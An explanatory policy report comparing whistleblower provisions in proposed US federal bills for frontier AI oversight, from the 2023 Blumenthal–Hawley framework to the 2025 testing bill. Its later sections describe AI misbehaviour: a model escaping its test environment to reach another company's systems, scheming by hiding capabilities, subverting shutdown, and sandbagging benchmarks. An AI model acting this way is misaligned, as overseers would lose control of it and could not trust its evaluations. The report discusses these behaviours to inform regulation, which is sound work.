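# Whistleblower protection in proposed federal frameworks for overseeing frontier AI

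## How whistleblower protection and AI regulation fit together

A whistleblower is someone inside or working for an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or a danger it creates. Whistleblower protection is employment law that forbids the organisation to punish that person for the report. The United States has built up this protection industry by industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Department of Labor, enforces 25 federal whistleblower statutes, according to its *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024). They cover airlines, nuclear plants, railways and food producers, among others, but none deals with artificial intelligence.

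Since 2023 members of Congress have proposed federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which most of the proposals define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that lawmakers in both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. The broadest proposals would put a federal agency, office or programme in charge of licensing, testing, incident reporting or outside audits. Some of these protect employees who report danger or lawbreaking, but several do not mention such employees. The omission matters because, as Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, the people who helped create a model are often the only ones able to identify its risks.

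### The parts of a whistleblower law

Federal whistleblower laws vary a good deal by sector, and older laws tend to be weaker. Five questions are enough to compare them: whom the law covers, which disclosures it protects, who may receive them, what it forbids employers to do, and what remedy it provides.

Whistleblower protection usually depends on an employment relationship. The typical statute covers current and former employees, and some add applicants, interns and volunteers, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a U.S. House of Representatives fact sheet. This limit matters in frontier AI because outsiders do some of the safety work. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends covering the firms that assess models for developers, as well as contractors, consultants, board members and anyone who helps a whistleblower.

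The law specifies which kinds of misconduct or danger a protected report can cover and how sure the whistleblower must be. Ganz and Koch favour a "reasonable belief" standard, which protects a whistleblower if a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed the same thing. An engineer who turns out to be wrong can therefore still be protected. Ganz and Koch also want the law to cover "duty speech", meaning reports that a worker makes as part of the job. A red-teamer, who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, reports hazards every week, and an employer could argue that these reports are ordinary work rather than whistleblowing.

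*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible recipients of a report into three levels: the employer, a government body and the public. A report is a protected disclosure only if both its content and its recipient qualify. Ganz and Koch advise against seeking protection for public disclosures, which they say would be unprecedented in the United States. That claim is too strong. According to the House fact sheet, some federal laws do protect public disclosures, and under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protection depends on the information disclosed. For AI companies, the practical argument for not extending protection to public disclosures is that a confidential report to an agency does not reveal trade secrets to competitors.

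An anti-retaliation provision forbids employers to punish whistleblowers and gives whistleblowers a remedy if they are punished. These provisions usually cover dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats and harassment, but tend to miss subtler methods, such as opening an internal investigation to discredit the whistleblower or suing for defamation. Contracts can also silence people before they report anything. In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. A clause voiding contractual waivers of whistleblower rights would make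 employees less dependent on press coverage to escape such agreements.

A ban on retaliation does little for workers who have no remedy. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act prohibits retaliation but gives victims no means of seeking relief. All 25 statutes on OSHA's chart allow reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages, and nine also allow punitive damages. Lost equity complicates remedies for AI workers because it can be a large share of their pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. They think case law probably lets a worker recover lost equity, but they would prefer the statute to guarantee this explicitly.

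### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

Whistleblower laws commonly use two standards for which reports qualify for protection. A lawbreaking standard protects a worker who reports a violation of a statute or regulation. A danger standard protects a worker who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal employees have had the danger standard for decades, and the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which is still a bill, would extend it to workers at AI companies.

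The aviation whistleblower statute, AIR21, protects reports about violations. Aviation is heavily regulated, so a mechanic who sees something dangerous can usually point to a rule that was broken. The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, counts approved manuals, approved training programmes and the terms of waivers among the standards that a report can concern. An engineer at a frontier developer (a company that trains frontier models) often has no such rule to cite. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, the United States had mostly not required pre-release safety testing, third-party audits or incident reporting for AI.

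Bullock and Arnold give an example. A company trains a new model, and a routine internal evaluation finds that users could manipulate it into planning and carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model anyway. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her. A prosecutor might find a broad criminal statute that fits, especially after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain that the company broke the law. It is therefore doubtful that she would have any legal recourse. Her position would be even weaker if the company had kept quiet about the results instead of misleading the public.

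Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter in June 2024 that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

One objection to a wide danger standard is that it could give a disgruntled employee cover for disclosing technical secrets. Another is that an agency or court would have to judge how serious a risk is without a rule for doing so. Bullock and Arnold accept the first concern but think that the words "substantial and specific", together with a limit on who may receive the report, address it. They also acknowledge that this wording would probably leave warnings about highly speculative future harms unprotected, which matters in a field where much of the concern is about what the next model might do. Sayidali and colleagues respond that courts have not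 read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

### The usual federal procedure

Sixteen of the 25 statutes on OSHA's chart share a test that favours the worker, and the AI bills borrow the accompanying procedure from AIR21. OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* sets out that procedure. A worker who has suffered retaliation files a complaint with the Department of Labor, within 90 days under AIR21 and within 180 under most of the others. She must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action. Under eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (2003), a dismissal shortly after the report is normally enough to meet this requirement for opening an investigation. The employer can still win, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done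 the same without the report. If the department finds reasonable cause, it issues a preliminary order, and any reinstatement takes effect at once, even if the employer objects and asks for a hearing before an administrative law judge. All sixteen statutes except AIR21 also let the worker sue in a federal district court if the department has not issued a final decision within a set period, which is 180 days for corporate fraud, 210 for most other subjects and 365 for nuclear safety.

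The option to leave the department's process matters because the department can be slow. Wilson and colleagues report that OSHA took nearly four years to investigate Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's complaint.

The courts have also not settled what a "contributing factor" is. Trevor Murray, a research strategist, lost his job at the securities firm UBS after he told his supervisor that its traders were pressing him to skew his reports. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024) that a whistleblower need not prove retaliatory intent. A year later the federal appeals court in New York threw out his jury verdict again. It held that the whistleblowing "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision", and that a tendency to influence the decision is not enough, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Murray's lawyers, in the *Murray v UBS Securities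 Petition* (2025), counted eight other circuits that accept the looser definition. The Supreme Court declined to take up the question in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). An AI law that uses the phrase without defining it will be subject to the same disagreement, and a worker in New York may have to prove more than one elsewhere.

### What an oversight body can add

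These protections concern the worker's job. They can reinstate her with back pay while the dangerous model stays on the market, so someone else must deal with the danger. Aviation divides the work this way. The FAA investigates the safety problem and the Department of Labor investigates the retaliation, according to the FAA's *AIR21 Whistleblower Protection Program*. The department must notify the FAA of every complaint it receives, and the FAA may fine a company that defies an order to remedy the retaliation.

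An oversight body for frontier AI could supplement an anti-retaliation provision by enforcing duties, such as a duty to test a model before release. Even a provision that protects only reports of lawbreaking would then cover more disclosures. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a legal duty to report test results truthfully would turn the employee's doubtful claim into a clear one. The body could also employ staff with the expertise to understand the disclosures. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical expertise, or ready access to it, and fear a weak response otherwise. They also propose deadlines modelled on the European Union's whistleblowing directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They consider the belief that nothing will happen the main deterrent to whistleblowing.

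Regulation can also give an agency the power to demand documents, interview staff and penalise the company for the conduct an employee reported. Without that power, the company risks only what it owes one employee, and Ganz and Koch point out that a large AI company can budget for such payouts. They propose fining companies a share of their revenue for retaliation.

Advocates often cite whistleblowers' record in other industries. Ganz and Koch, for example, repeat an estimate that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud in those industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. The estimate is good evidence that insiders notice things auditors miss. But fraud is already a crime that agencies are ready to pursue, so the estimate is much weaker evidence of what protection would achieve in AI, which has few rules and no regulator.

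### Duty, channel and protection

Three kinds of provision in AI bills are easy to confuse. The first, found in several proposals, requires a developer to tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model. The second creates a channel, such as a hotline or web form, through which anyone may send information to the oversight body. The third protects people who use that channel.

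Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer decides to keep quiet. The reporting duty makes that silence unlawful, but the oversight body still has to learn of the theft. The channel lets an engineer report it. If the developer traces the report to her and fires her, only an anti-retaliation provision gives her a claim against the company.

In aviation, the channel for reporting is separate from the legal protection against retaliation. Members of the public can use the FAA Hotline, but AIR21 protects only employees of airlines, aircraft and component manufacturers, and their contractors and subcontractors. The FAA warns that filing a report gives even these employees no special status, and that the law helps them only after their employer has retaliated.

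### What AI employees have today

Private-sector AI employees have no federal whistleblower statute, so they rely on laws that Congress and the states wrote for other purposes. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects complaints about workplace safety, but a worker has only 30 days to file a retaliation claim, which requires proof that the employer would not have retaliated had the worker not complained. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects reports of fraud and of breaches of securities rules at companies with registered securities, along with their subsidiaries and contractors. It therefore covers frontier developers that list their shares and AI laboratories owned by listed companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the law protects a disclosure about a model only if it involves fraud or a securities violation.

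A few other federal laws cover specific situations. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report financial misconduct to the securities and commodities regulators, and a criminal statute forbids retaliation against anyone who gives truthful information about a federal offence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects whistleblowers from liability when they pass trade secrets to an attorney or a government official.

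State law protects whistleblowers unevenly. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states where courts recognise a "public policy" exception that can protect a dismissed whistleblower, though courts have required the worker to identify a specific statutory violation. Bullock and Arnold call California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies. That statute covers only reports of lawbreaking, but the state's SB 53 now also protects reports of catastrophic AI risks. New York protects reports of danger more generally. Sayidali and colleagues treat it as the only state that does so, while Ganz and Koch say a few do.

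Employees have tried to use fraud laws to raise AI safety concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI employees filed a complaint under securities law, arguing among other things that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that if a company had made no public commitments, its employees would have no fraud to report, even if it built something just as dangerous.

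## The Senate licensing frameworks of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, two bipartisan groups of senators proposed requiring companies to get a government licence for the most capable AI models. Under a licensing system, officials decide whether a company may go ahead with a model, largely on evidence the company supplies. The company's own staff are the people most likely to know if that evidence is incomplete, but neither framework has a whistleblower clause, and neither does the bill that grew out of the 2024 framework.

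### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. They led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The framework sets out principles but contains no statutory text.

Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The page sets these requirements for company procedures but no level of safety that a model must reach, so much would depend on whether the procedures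 worked in practice.

The oversight body could audit companies that apply for licences. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. The body's personnel would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules, to keep the industry from capturing it and to limit the "revolving door" between the regulator and the companies it regulates.

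The framework calls for private rights of action, which would let people sue without waiting for the government when a model breaches their privacy, violates their civil rights or causes other harm that the law recognises. It would also make clear that AI companies cannot rely on Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The oversight body would run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up models and see when significant adverse incidents had occurred. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it.

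The published text has no whistleblower clause. Its only reference to workers outside the oversight body is an instruction to monitor AI's effects on employment. None of the other provisions would protect whistleblowers. The right to sue covers harm done by a model, so it would not help an engineer whose employer dismissed her for reporting a problem. The conflict-of-interest rules apply to officials and do not limit how a company may treat its staff.

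Insiders could have reported on several parts of this system, most obviously compliance with the licence conditions. A company can maintain a testing programme but cut the tests short to meet a launch date, and the testers would know. Incident reporting depends on the company to decide what counts as an adverse incident. An employee who disagreed could tell the oversight body, which could then correct the public database. A tip would also help auditors decide which records to request and whom to interview.

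Blumenthal and Hawley may have meant to settle the details of whistleblower protection when they drafted a bill. Their one-page outline could not cover everything, but it did include watermarks on deepfakes and a right to human review of automated decisions. Witnesses raised whistleblowing with the two senators almost immediately, and again a year later.

### What witnesses asked the two senators for

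The subcommittee took evidence on the framework on 12 September 2023. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, told the senators that they must protect researchers and whistleblowers. He wanted wider exceptions to nondisclosure agreements, modelled on the "Silenced No More" laws of California and Washington, according to Reeves (2023) in *Experts Highlight Need for Whistleblower Protections in Senate Hearing on AI Regulation*. He also proposed changes to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, so that outside researchers could look for abuses in AI systems. Reeves, who worked for a whistleblower law firm, went further and suggested an AI agency with its own whistleblower programme, like those of the securities, commodities and tax authorities.

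The same subcommittee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives" on 17 September 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) page lists four witnesses. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's nonprofit board until November 2023. William Saunders had researched AI control at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell had been a research scientist at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta.

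Three of the four witnesses asked for whistleblower protection in their opening statements. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) lists it among a few "basic building blocks" for AI policy, along with transparency rules and independent audits. Toner wanted employees to have clear legal channels for raising safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. Mitchell asked for stronger protections and more resources to help workers disclose high-risk systems that their employers were developing without enough transparency, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2024). Harris did not raise the subject. He said the framework "already has so many of the answers" and praised its licensing, liability and content-labelling proposals.

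Saunders gave the most specific account of what employees need. In the full hearing record, published in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he recalled OpenAI's restrictive exit agreement and added that departing employees had to keep the agreement itself secret. He testified that employees who want to report a problem need to know whom in government to contact, and that this person will understand the issue and have some power to act. He said they also need legal protection that covers suspected harms or risks to society as well as suspected violations of law.

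Mitchell said that as an employee she had tried to work out for herself when whistleblowing would breach a nondisclosure agreement, because her employer offered no information on the subject. She suggested an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions before deciding whether to report anything, and proposed that companies cover whistleblowing when they train new staff.

Toner said that when a company has broken no clear rule, its employees have to guess whether a concern is financial enough for securities law to protect them. She added that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules".

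The senators did not tie any of this to their framework. Blumenthal opened the hearing by listing the framework's principles as licensing, independent oversight, watermarking and enforcement, and invited the witnesses to suggest improvements. Right after asking for a point of contact and legal protection, Saunders said that an independent oversight organisation like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed would be an important step. In his second round of questions, Blumenthal brought up whistleblowers himself and asked the witnesses to say more. He agreed with Toner that a company's failure to build in safety features might be unethical and harmful without being illegal, and that a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover it. He called this "a very important point", and then asked whether companies' pay and promotion policies reward safety work. Hawley thanked the witnesses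 for speaking up but asked nothing about whistleblower protection.

Blumenthal told the hearing he hoped the text of a bill would be available "very, very shortly". The two senators' later bill on frontier models, the AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was based on testing instead.

### The April 2024 framework

Another group of senators had meanwhile proposed a narrower scheme. On 16 April 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* to the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and the three colleagues working with him on AI legislation, with a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2024). The framework covers only the risk that AI could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

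The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold taken from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A model would also have to be broadly capable or intended for use in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

Under the framework, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report large purchases or usage and check who their customers were. A developer would notify the oversight body before starting a training run. During development, it would have to build in safeguards against the four dangers and follow cybersecurity standards that protect the model from theft and premature leaks. The framework says developers "could be required" to report on these steps, so it does not commit to requiring even self-reporting during development.

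Before releasing a model, the developer would undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The licence's tier would determine how widely the company could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it. A riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in a limited form. The evaluation would consider only whether the developer had put in sufficient safeguards against the four dangers.

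The tiers make accurate information more valuable. With a yes-or-no licence, a developer has reason to make its results look better only if the model might fail. With tiers, even a developer that is sure to get some licence benefits from making its model look safer than it is, because a better rating opens a larger market. The effects of a mistaken rating could also be permanent, since nobody can recall an open-source model once people have copied it.

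The senators left open who would run the system and offered four options:

- an interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for security risks
- the Department of Commerce, using its standards institute (NIST) and its export-control bureau
- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
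- a new agency

Whichever oversight body they chose, its staff would include AI scientists and engineers, along with experts in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. These staff could understand a technical disclosure, which was one of Saunders's requirements.

But the framework has no whistleblower clause and gives employees no channel to those experts. The choice among the four options would have mattered to an employee with something to report. A single agency can publish a telephone number and take responsibility for what it learns. If a committee of departments is in charge, it may be less clear who answers the call or which member must act on the information.

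The senators described their letter as "an attempt to start a dialogue" and invited comments. They said the framework would add to proposals on other AI risks rather than replace them. The omission of whistleblower protection may therefore mean only that they had not considered it, or that they expected another bill to cover it. The bill they introduced eight months later is better evidence of what they thought a frontier AI law needed.

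### The bill that followed: S. 5616

On 19 December 2024, the same four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a new Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. It would authorise $50 million for the office and let it hire up to 50 people outside normal civil service rules, including pay rules. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

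The bill drops the licence and has the office design an evaluation instead. The evaluation would measure how far a model increases the risk of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat over a "baseline risk", defined as what a person could do without access to such a model. The developer would run the evaluation and send the office the results, with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days, but would not have to. Officials would score the results against a standard rubric and could demand any further material they considered necessary. If they found that the model posed insufficiently mitigated risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit its deployment. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

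In effect, the office has a veto but does not have to use it. The bill does not expressly require a developer to wait for an answer, although it allows the secretary to set timelines by regulation. It also omits the April framework's requirement to give notice before a training run.

Under the bill, a person who knowingly deploys a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. For any other breach of the law or its regulations, the under secretary would impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. The prison term therefore applies only after the office has reviewed a model and banned it. If a developer submits misleading results and the office never opens a review as a result, the model is not prohibited and the bill's criminal penalty does not apply. Other federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a government agency, but prosecutors would first have to learn of the lie.

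S. 5616 does not protect employees from retaliation, give them a channel for confidential reports or limit nondisclosure agreements. The office would have to establish procedures to protect proprietary or sensitive information, but only information submitted under the bill's reporting requirements, which apply to developers, data centres, chip sellers and cloud providers. These procedures would probably not cover an engineer who wrote to the office on her own initiative, because she would not be submitting a required report.

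The bill would also leave some dangers uncovered. It defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for months without triggering the evaluation or the veto, although the standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity would still apply. The office could require tests only for the five listed risks. An engineer who discovered that a model was deceiving its supervisors might therefore have no violation to report if the model had no unusual ability to help with weapons or hacking.

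The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* did not become law, and AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct.

### A model bill with a whistleblower section

On 9 April 2024, a week before the Romney group sent its letter, the Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, released a complete model licensing bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists six key provisions, including protection for whistleblowers who report "concerns or violations". The word "concerns" suggests that the protection would cover more than reports of lawbreaking, although how much more would depend on the statutory definition.

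The rest of the model bill is much stricter than anything the senators proposed. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through it section by section. The bill would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four levels of concern. Developers of medium-concern systems, initially those trained with at least 10^24 operations, would register their training plans and test each month for new capabilities. They would have to stop training if a system scored 80 percent on any one of certain benchmarks. For high-concern systems, a company would need separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the model's weights, and deployment. Panels of three randomly selected judges would score each application, with a target of 60 days for a decision.

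Some of the scoring factors depend on knowledge that a company's staff have and outsiders lack. These include the applicant's willingness to carry out the safety plans it describes and its record of forecasting what its systems will be able to do. Even if an application contains an excellent plan, the engineers are the ones who know whether management intends to follow it.

The model bill would also make it a felony, with a sentence of 10 to 25 years, to knowingly make a false statement in an application or fraudulently promise safety precautions. Submitting a knowingly misleading or incomplete application would be a misdemeanour, as would deliberately lowering a system's benchmark score to attract less scrutiny. thezvi thought that rigging a benchmark should be a felony too. An outsider would struggle to detect such rigging, because a low score looks the same whether the system is weak or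 the testers held it back.

The Center for AI Policy thus combined audits, permits and long prison terms with a whistleblower section, so its staff evidently did not think strong penalties were a reason to leave employees out. Critics objected strongly to other parts of the model bill. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the proposal an unconstitutional system of "prior restraint", the legal term for requiring government approval before someone may speak or publish. Matt Mittelsteadt attacked the severability clause, which tells courts how to treat the rest of the law if they find part of it unconstitutional. Critics also objected to the emergency powers the bill would give the president. thezvi worried that officials could use their discretion over permits to favour established companies or punish unpopular ones, but described whistleblower protection as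 obviously right.

The group soon began promoting that section without the rest. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2024, the Center for AI Policy acknowledged that an election year left little room for major legislation and proposed three narrower measures on which it hoped to build consensus: cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. In a 2025 paper by Wilson and colleagues, the group and several partners supported Senator Chuck Grassley's separate whistleblower bill.

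### Why a licensing body needs information from insiders

A licence can make a false safety claim more dangerous. Without licensing, customers and other officials at least know that nobody in government has checked a new model. Once an agency approves it, they may reasonably be less cautious. If the agency relied on incomplete test results, its approval makes the company's mistake or deception more credible.

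A licence application can be misleading even when every sentence in it is true. At the 2024 hearing, Hawley quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had told the same subcommittee the year before that the company conducted extensive testing and brought in outside experts before releasing any new system. Hawley asked Toner whether this was accurate. According to Hendrix's transcript, she answered that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real questions were how much was enough, who decided and under what incentives. An application could use the same words for a safety team that joined a project at the start and one that got a couple of weeks before the launch.

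The same problem would affect the evaluation in S. 5616, because its result depends on how hard the testers try to get dangerous help from a model. A company that tries half-heartedly will honestly report a low figure. The office could compare that figure with its rubric and demand more documents, but these may not show what the testers chose not to attempt.

The witnesses described problems that a licensing body might not learn about from an application. Saunders said that for long periods at OpenAI, security vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other employees bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Toner, citing public reports, said Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to clear deployments. Hawley also quoted an earlier statement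 by Toner that Altman had given OpenAI's directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If a company's directors can have trouble getting a full account, an agency that reads its application is unlikely to get one without help.

These accounts come from people who had left the industry's leading companies or fallen out with them, and the companies did not testify that day. But the accounts are specific, and an inspector with access to the records could check them.

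That last point supports the main argument against a whistleblower clause, that audits and penalties might be enough. An auditor with access to logs, staff and the model does not have to wait for an employee to risk her career by reporting a problem. Toner told the senators that independent audits are central to effective regulation in many sectors, and that without them lawmakers must rely on "companies' own representations". She proposed that a federal authority license the auditors, who could examine confidential material without making it public. Mitchell suggested that government staff work inside the companies under nondisclosure agreements. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) made independent private audits the basis for permits in a revised version of its model bill.

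A licensing law would also extend existing whistleblower protections to more reports, because breaking a licence condition would violate federal law. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of federal violations as well as state ones, so many employees of the leading developers might be able to use it even if Congress added no whistleblower clause. Such a clause would have drawbacks, because a mistaken or malicious report in the middle of a 90-day review could delay a product worth billions of dollars, and officials would have to spend part of the 90 days investigating it.

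The argument is stronger for the 2023 framework than for the two proposals of 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley would have let their oversight body audit applicants. The April 2024 framework requires an evaluation but does not say who would carry it out. The U.S. Senate bill leaves the evaluation to the developer and gives the office no general audit power. The office could only demand further material during a review and, if its procedures provided for it, verify compliance with the cybersecurity standards. Without audits or whistleblowers, a regulator has few ways to check a developer's account.

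Penalties work only if someone detects the offence. A company that cared only about money would hide a bad test result whenever the expected gain exceeded the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. Under S. 5616, a single breach that lasted a full year would cost at most $365 million in fines. If the company put the chance of discovery at one in ten, the expected fine would be $36.5 million, a small sum in an industry where, as Toner testified, developing advanced AI takes billions of dollars and perhaps hundreds of billions. Congress could raise the fine or threaten executives with prison, as the Center for AI Policy proposed. Protecting whistleblowers would instead raise the chance of discovery, making any penalty more effective. Nuclear licensing has long combined inspections with legal protection for workers who report problems.

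Existing state law would protect only some of the reports a licensing body needs. Employees outside California would depend on their own state's law. Even in California, the general statute would protect a report about a breach of a licence condition but not one about a danger the licence didn't cover. The Institute for Law & AI's 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, which advised the state on frontier AI, suggest that policymakers consider protecting reports of such dangers as well. The senators' 2024 proposals covered only a short list of weapons and cyber risks, so many such dangers would have fallen outside the rules. An employee who reported one would have had much the same protection as before the law passed, even though the government might have approved the model.

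## The 2025 testing bill and the separate whistleblower bill

In 2025, senators proposed whistleblower protection and frontier AI oversight in two separate bills. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) on 15 May. On 29 September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would require developers to take part in federal testing. Hawley had already cosponsored Grassley's bill, but his own bill does not mention whistleblower protection. Grassley's bill went to the health and labour committee, and the testing bill went to the commerce committee. Neither bill refers to the other, and Congress could pass either one alone.

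### How the testing bill would work

S. 2938 covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The department therefore could not extend the bill on its own to a model that reached dangerous capabilities with less computing power. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The term includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so the duties begin before the model exists, whereas S. 5616 tied its evaluation to deployment.

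Each developer would have to participate in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of enactment. The developer would also have to give the Secretary, on request, whatever is needed for the programme, which can include the model's code, training data, weights and interface, and detailed information about its architecture and training. These are among a developer's most valuable secrets, yet the bill has no clause on how the department must protect them.

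Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting both obligations. As in S. 5616, deployment means giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release. The fine for any breach would be at least $1 million a day, which was the maximum in S. 5616. A developer that withheld requested data for 30 days would therefore owe at least $30 million. The bill does not specify which official would impose the fine or how a developer could contest it.

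The bill would ban deployment by developers that do not cooperate with the programme, regardless of how safe their models are. A developer that joins and hands over everything may release a model even if government testers find it dangerous. The programme would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill would not require the developer to follow that advice. Under S. 5616, an official could have blocked the release.

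The programme would offer standardised, classified evaluations of how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Testers would have to use jailbreaking techniques (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) that match or exceed those they expect in the real world. Red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Independent assessors would also examine models where feasible.

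Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight based on the test results, and would update it at least once a year. The plan would recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures, and could propose a new agency. The programme would also develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. S. 2938 is therefore closer to a compulsory study meant to inform later regulation than to a licensing system.

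### Incidents with no way to report them

The bill defines an adverse AI incident broadly. The definition covers loss of control, scheming, a risk that an adversary will use the system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. It also covers attempts at any of these. Loss of control includes a model departing from its operators' rules, exceeding the scope they intended or subverting a shutdown mechanism. Scheming means deceiving designers or operators, for example by hiding the model's true capabilities.

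Engineers at a frontier developer might well see such things, but the bill uses the definition only to specify what the programme's tests should measure. It does not require developers to report actual incidents, although the 2023 framework had called for this. It also gives employees no channel for reporting to the department and no protection from retaliation.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during cybersecurity evaluations, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This would almost certainly count as loss of control under S. 2938 if the operators had not intended the model to leave the test environment. Even then, the developer would have to disclose the incident only if the Secretary requested information that covered it. The bill would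 not protect an engineer from dismissal if she contacted the department on her own initiative.

Access to the weights makes the department less dependent on what a company tells it. Under S. 5616 the developer would run the evaluation, but under the testing bill government testers could examine the model themselves. Tests are less useful for finding out what a company has done. They may not reveal that a model misbehaved during training and its developer kept quiet, or that a company submitted one version and released another. A model that hides its capabilities may also look harmless in an evaluation, even when the engineers who trained it have reason to doubt the result.

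Any errors in the programme's data would carry over into the permanent plan, because the Secretary must base the plan on that data. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days left to test models and write the first plan. The bill does not list employee reporting among the plan's required contents, though the Secretary could still recommend it.

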